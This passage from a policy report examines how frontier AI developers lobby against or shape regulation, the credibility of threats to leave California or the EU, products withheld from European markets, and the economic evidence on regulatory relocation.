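Officials who had first refused any pause gave the companies a delay of 12 to 16 months instead of two years. The Commission said its main reason was that the European standards bodies had fallen behind with the technical standards that explain how to comply. Either the lobbying or the late standards might have been enough to cause the delay. The industry's influence depends on whether the EU would have delayed the duties even if the standards had been ready. The best evidence would be the Commission's internal papers from the autumn of 2025.

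Frontier developers gained less from the delay than the headlines implied. It mostly helps companies that build or use AI for particular tasks, and the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

### Public support, private opposition and the case for one national rule

Critics accuse AI companies of asking for regulation in public and fighting it in private. In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. In June, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. These positions are consistent, since GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted to license, but the public learned of the European request from a journalist rather than from OpenAI.

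Most of the opposition since then has been open. OpenAI published its letters against SB 1047 and about SB 53, and its president's donations are on the public record. A fairer criticism is that companies endorse regulation in general but object to most of the bills that would regulate them. On this count Anthropic does better than OpenAI, because it gave cautious support to SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53 when each bill could still have failed. Anthropic also asked for weaker enforcement in 2024, though it did so in a public letter. Its critics say it wants rules that hinder competitors. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that charge and the company's reply that its concern about safety is genuine.

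The companies' main argument against state laws is that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. The CCIA, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue its own economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that no independent estimate supports the figure.

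Differences between state laws can be a real burden on a company that sells hiring software or medical tools in every state. The argument is weaker so far for frontier developers, because only three states have laws aimed at them, those laws closely resemble each other, and developers have written one framework for all three states. This could change quickly, because Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and many of their candidates had promised to regulate technology.

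A national rule would also serve the public better than a patchwork of state laws if it were strict enough, since a model released in Texas is available in California within seconds. But the industry's proposals usually combine uniformity with leniency, although a uniform rule could be strict. Leading the Future says it supports a "responsible national framework", which NOTUS describes as a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. A developer that cares mainly about uniformity could show it by supporting a national law that bars stricter state rules but includes Illinois's yearly audits and New York's 72-hour deadline.

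## Relocation, market withdrawal and threats to leave

A company that can't stop or soften a law may try to avoid being subject to it. People often use "leaving" for five different moves, each of which frees a company from different rules.

| Move | Rules it can escape | Rules that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Changing legal domicile, the place under whose law the company exists | Corporate law, such as directors' duties and stockholders' rights to sue | Rules on products, staff and data |
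| Moving headquarters and staff | Local employment law and some taxes | Rules on whatever the company still sells there |
| Training models elsewhere | Rules on training itself and on data centres | Rules that apply when the company offers the model |
| Withholding a product | Duties that come with that product in that market | Duties that come with its other products there |
| Abandoning the market | Nearly all duties that depend on doing business there | Liability for past conduct, and the law of the company's home |

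Where a company is incorporated can matter a great deal for rules about how it governs itself. OpenAI works mainly in San Francisco, but it is incorporated in Delaware, which allowed that state's attorney general to review its restructuring for more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025).

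OpenAI could not have escaped California's supervision by changing its domicile or moving its headquarters unless its business and its charitable assets had also left the state. According to the memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General, the state supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there.

Training a model abroad can help a company avoid a country's rules on training. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for using its pictures to train an image generator. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent this. According to its preamble, a company offering a general-purpose model in the EU needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, regardless of where it trained the model.

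### Why moving an office doesn't escape a market-access rule

A market-access rule applies to any company that sells or operates in a territory, wherever the company is based. American states have long used such rules. California, for example, bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Pork producers argued that California was regulating farms in Iowa, but the Supreme Court rejected their challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

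Suppose OpenAI moved its headquarters and all its employees from San Francisco to Austin, Texas, but kept selling ChatGPT to Californians. SB 53 defines a large frontier developer by computing power and revenue, not by address, so OpenAI would still qualify and have to follow its published framework. Training in Texas wouldn't exempt it either. OpenAI already has a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas, and xAI trains models in Memphis, Tennessee.

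The move might weaken California's power to regulate what happens inside the company. California courts presume that a state law doesn't cover conduct entirely outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to. OpenAI could therefore argue that it didn't have to give California summaries of the risks from models that only its Texas staff used. The argument would be much weaker for a model that it also sold in California.

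CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, points out that the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk already apply to developers outside the EU that place a model on the European market. The Act also requires these developers to appoint a representative in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have their headquarters in California, and moving operations out of Europe would not release them from these duties while they still sell there.

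A regulator may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no local offices or bank accounts, but it can block the company's access to customers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes this power, which the Commission has held since August. Italy took a similar step against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025. When the Italian data protection authority asked how DeepSeek handled personal data, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority disagreed and ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores.

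### Three threats and what followed

In May 2023, Sam Altman told an audience in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft. He added, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." According to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023), OpenAI was worried about a proposal to class systems such as GPT-4 as high-risk and another to make developers disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material.

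Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Two days after the London event, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave (DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023)).

OpenAI got part of what it wanted. The final Act doesn't treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but it does require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Altman's remark probably had little influence on this outcome, since OpenAI was also lobbying European officials in private and several European governments wanted lighter rules for their own developers. OpenAI has since become more committed to Europe, signing the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 and announcing in August 2026 that it would start selling advertising in 31 European countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026).

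In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Scott Wiener that California's SB 1047 could lead "world-class Californian engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the State" (ANSA's *OpenAI opposes California AI bill* (2024)). Kwon was predicting what other people would do and did not commit OpenAI to leaving. Wiener called it a "tired argument" and pointed out that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a developer would gain nothing by moving away. An engineer might still have moved to join a start-up that sold nothing in California, but few start-ups would want to give up those customers.

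Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, giving reasons that didn't depend on anyone leaving. The warning may still have influenced him, since a governor who fears losing an industry may prefer to give other reasons in public.

In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if officials blocked the company's restructuring. SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California* (2025) reports that the move was described as a "last-ditch" option and that OpenAI could have lost about $19 billion in funding without the restructuring. A spokesperson denied the report, telling the San Francisco Chronicle that OpenAI was proud to be a California company and had "no plans to leave".

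The property news site Bisnow reported in *Report Says OpenAI Could Leave California, But Company Denies It* that OpenAI had leased roughly 800,000 square feet of offices. A company can sublet its offices, but it needs its researchers' agreement to move them to another state, and many of them could find work at a rival nearby.

OpenAI never publicly threatened to leave California, but its future there became part of the settlement. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path*, Altman assured Attorney General Rob Bonta in October that the company would stay and expand, which helped win approval for the restructuring. The memorandum also includes OpenAI's statement that it creates thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic benefit for California each year.

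If OpenAI had never intended to leave California, it gave up nothing by promising to stay, and the promise was valuable to Bonta only because he couldn't be sure it would stay otherwise. OpenAI also agreed to keep both headquarters in the state only subject to the directors' legal duties and the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission, so the directors could still approve a move, after giving the state notice, if they concluded that the mission required it.

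On 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, warned that inconsistent state rules might lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers was thinking particularly of smaller businesses. The warning is more believable for them than it would be for OpenAI.

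### Products that developers withheld or delayed

Developers withhold products much more often than they abandon markets. The best evidence is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which analyses 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 percent of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK.

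The researchers tentatively concluded that regulation was the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays or non-releases, but its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) notes the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

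GovAI hasn't put the study through formal peer review, and the researchers had to infer causes from public sources. A company that isn't ready to launch in Germany may blame German regulators. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in Britain, Japan and several other countries in February 2025, and in the EU on 13 March. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out Operator to more countries* (2025) reports only that OpenAI was still working on EU availability. The delay of about three weeks could have been due to legal work, translation or a shortage of computers.

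Other products took longer to reach Europe. OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, according to a commentary in Fortune (2025). GovAI found that Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model. Software developers in Europe could use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day, so the delay inconvenienced consumers more than businesses.

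Meta went furthest. In July 2024 it announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images and sound as well as text, "but not in the EU" because European regulation was unpredictable (Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*). In 2025 the licence for Llama 4 likewise gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to use its multimodal models, though Europeans could use products that others had built with them. Meta kept its profitable products, Facebook and Instagram, running in Europe and withheld one that earned it little directly.

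Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, regulators could avoid some delays by explaining existing rules sooner, without weakening them. Delays have become rarer, and GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

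A larger dispute in 2026 involves Apple, which isn't usually counted among the frontier developers. In June it announced that it would not offer its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones or iPads in the EU. The obstacle is the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to let rival assistants work with its devices. Apple argued that this would expose users' private data, and blamed regulators for refusing its proposals (Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*).

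The Commission blamed Apple. A Commission spokesman, quoted in PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*, said Apple had simply asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. Apple released the assistant in September to users in Britain, but not in the EU or China (ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*). It still sells iPhones in the EU. PhoneArena puts Europe at nearly 27 percent of Apple's sales, though Apple's accounts count India, the Middle East and Africa as part of Europe. Withholding one feature lets Apple put pressure on the Commission at a tiny fraction of the cost of leaving.

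A company's home government can also keep a model out of foreign markets. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. It began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. European rules played no part in this, so a simple count of products missing from Europe would overstate the effect of European law.

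GovAI counted releases, not offices or training sites, so its count can't be used to determine whether AI rules have made any developer relocate. Companies can also move for other reasons. In 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would move its headquarters from California to Texas, but he blamed a California law about schools and gender identity. New data centres in Texas are also weak evidence that developers are moving to escape regulation, because they go there for land and electricity.

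### An illustration of what leaving would cost

A hypothetical developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, of which 15 percent, or $3 billion, comes from the EU. It keeps 40 cents of every dollar of EU revenue after paying for the computing and staff needed to serve customers there. Complying with EU rules costs it $50 million a year.

- If it stays and complies, it earns $1.2 billion from Europe and spends $50 million on compliance, which leaves $1.15 billion.
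- If it leaves, it saves the $50 million and loses the $1.2 billion.

Compliance would have to become 24 times as expensive before the developer saved money by leaving. The maximum fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, $600 million for a company of this size, is half of what the developer would lose by leaving. It would do better to pay that fine every year than to leave, if the Commission allowed it. This is one reason the Commission's power to restrict a model matters more than the fine.

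For a company with revenue of $600 million and the same proportions, European sales are worth $36 million a year. If compliance also costs it $50 million, it should leave. The same rule can therefore drive out a small company but have little effect on a large one.

Withholding one product involves a different calculation from leaving Europe. Suppose the large developer expects a new video tool to earn $40 million a year there after running costs, but launching now would require $50 million of legal and technical work. If it waits six months for clearer guidance, that work will cost only $10 million. Launching now would lose $10 million in the first year, while waiting would earn $10 million ($20 million from half a year's earnings, less the $10 million), so the company does better to delay. This may be why delays are common among companies that would not consider leaving Europe.

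The example leaves out what rivals would do. If OpenAI left Europe, Google could take over many of its customers and spend the profits on better models, which would make leaving even more expensive. But a company might accept a loss in one small market if it thought this would discourage the governments of larger markets from copying the rule.

### Evidence from factories

Economists have studied similar questions for decades through the pollution haven hypothesis, the idea that dirty industries move to places with weak environmental rules. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and found that strict rules can reduce trade, employment and investment in the short run, especially in heavily polluting industries. But the effects were small compared with those of factors such as transport costs, access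 to customers and the quality of local workers.

A 2015 study compared energy prices and trade in 42 countries and 62 manufacturing sectors from 1996 to 2011. When the difference in energy prices between two countries' industries widened by 10 percent, imports rose by only 0.2 percent. Rema Hanna found somewhat more movement in a 2010 study, which reported that American multinationals subject to stricter air pollution rules increased their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent.

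Companies seem to move more easily within a country than between countries. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that had to tighten their air pollution rules with counties that did not. Over 15 years, the counties with tighter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs may have moved to the less regulated counties, so the national loss could have been much smaller. This suggests that an AI company is more likely to leave California for Texas than to leave the United States.

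These studies probably overstate the danger that AI laws will drive companies away. A factory that moves from Ohio to Mexico escapes Ohio's pollution rules and can still sell its steel in Ohio, but a developer that moves from San Francisco to Austin doesn't escape SB 53 unless it also stops selling in California. The evidence is more relevant to a law that applied where training happens, such as a state limit on computing power.

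AI developers can't move a finished data centre, but they keep building new ones for training and can choose another state each time. Copying a trained model to the new site takes little effort. Researchers are harder to move, because there are few of them and many live close to several possible employers. Legislators therefore have more reason to worry about relocation when they regulate data centres than when they regulate what research staff do. Developers also have far fewer sites than the steel or chemical industry, so a single decision about location could have a large effect that an average across thousands of factories would not predict.

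### The California effect and the Brussels effect

Strict rules in a large market sometimes spread instead of driving companies out. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. His main example was California's limits on car exhaust, which were stricter than the rest of the country's. Carmakers met them because they wanted to sell cars in the state. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level and let California go further. In 1994, twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer limits.

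Vogel also described German carmakers' support for stricter European limits. These companies already built cleaner cars for California, so they had less to fear from strict rules at home. The limits were harder for their French and Italian rivals to meet, so supporting them was another way of raising rivals' costs.

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, made a related argument about the EU in a 2012 article and in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She listed five conditions under which companies apply European rules worldwide. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate and the will to set strict rules. The rules must cover something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and it must be impractical for a company to make a separate version for Europe. Mergers clearly meet the last condition, because two companies can't merge in America and stay separate in Europe. In 2001 the EU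 blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the American authorities had cleared it.

Vogel and Bradford relied on case studies, which can show how rules spread but not how often. Cases where a company made a separate version for Europe are also easier to overlook, because the rules didn't spread.

Frontier developers meet most of Bradford's conditions, but whether they meet the last one depends on the duty. Testing a model for dangerous abilities produces information about the model itself, so a company that does this for Europe has also done it for its other markets. Several developers have also chosen to use one safety framework for three American states. Product features and licence terms are easier to vary by region. Meta could write an exception for Europeans into a licence, and Apple can switch off an assistant by region. The American order against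 Anthropic covered only foreigners, but it stopped Americans from using the models too, because the company couldn't separate the two groups.

California's influence over cars also depended on federal permission, which Congress withdrew in 2025 for the state's newest standards. Federal preemption could similarly end the state's influence over AI.

### Apps that disappeared after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a better comparison for market withdrawal. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

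The researchers also modeled how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch one, and estimated that in the long run the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. The estimate doesn't count any benefit from better privacy. It also depends heavily on comparing the app store before and after the law, so it could include the effects of other changes at the time.

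This is compatible with the evidence on factories, because an app developer can leave by deleting a file, and many of the apps earned almost nothing. These developers resemble the company in the illustration with $36 million at stake, but are much smaller. Frontier developers have far more to lose. The GDPR findings are more relevant to start-ups that build on other companies' models. These start-ups are also missing from GovAI's data, because GovAI can count a model that Google released late in Europe but not a product that a start-up never launched.

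### Why an empty threat can work

Legislators can't see a company's private plans. Suppose a state expects a safety law to prevent $30 million of harm a year, and a developer contributes $1 billion a year to its economy, about the amount OpenAI claimed for California. If legislators think the law has a 5 percent chance of driving the developer away, the expected loss from passing it is $50 million a year. The expected loss exceeds the benefit at any chance above 3 percent, so legislators might reasonably drop the law even if the developer's managers know they would never leave.

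Lawmakers also face political pressure because newspapers can report the jobs lost when a company leaves and who voted for the bill, while nobody knows which accidents a safety law prevented. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that businesses don't need to make threats, because jobs disappear automatically when a reform discourages investment, and officials learn to avoid such reforms. OpenAI's case in 2025 was similar, since the company denied that it planned to move and still received credit for promising to stay.

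A company can threaten to leave a market even if it intends to stay, so legislators should give little weight to the threat alone. A threat is more believable when the company would lose little by carrying it out and would escape the rule by doing so. Facebook's dispute with Australia in 2021 met both conditions. A proposed law would have made the company pay news publishers. Facebook said news made up less than 4 percent of what people saw in their feeds, and it blocked news throughout the country. It reversed the ban within about a week, after the government agreed to amend the bill. Meta also blocked news in Canada in 2023 over a similar law, but the government went ahead with it.

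A threat to leave is believable if leaving would free the company from the law and wouldn't be too expensive. Altman's remark about Europe met only the first condition, because leaving would have freed OpenAI from the AI Act but would have been enormously expensive. The warning about SB 1047 failed the first condition, because a company that moved would still have had to obey the bill if it served Californians. A threat to withhold a single model is much more believable than either, and legislators can't prevent it by applying the law to every company that serves their market. They can make it less effective by publishing guidance early, since a company that knows what the law requires has less reason to delay a release.

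Legislators can also ask a company which of the five moves it has in mind, which duty that move would let it avoid and how much the move would cost. They can look for preparations, such as new leases elsewhere or offers to relocate staff, because a company that is serious about leaving has probably begun to spend money on it.
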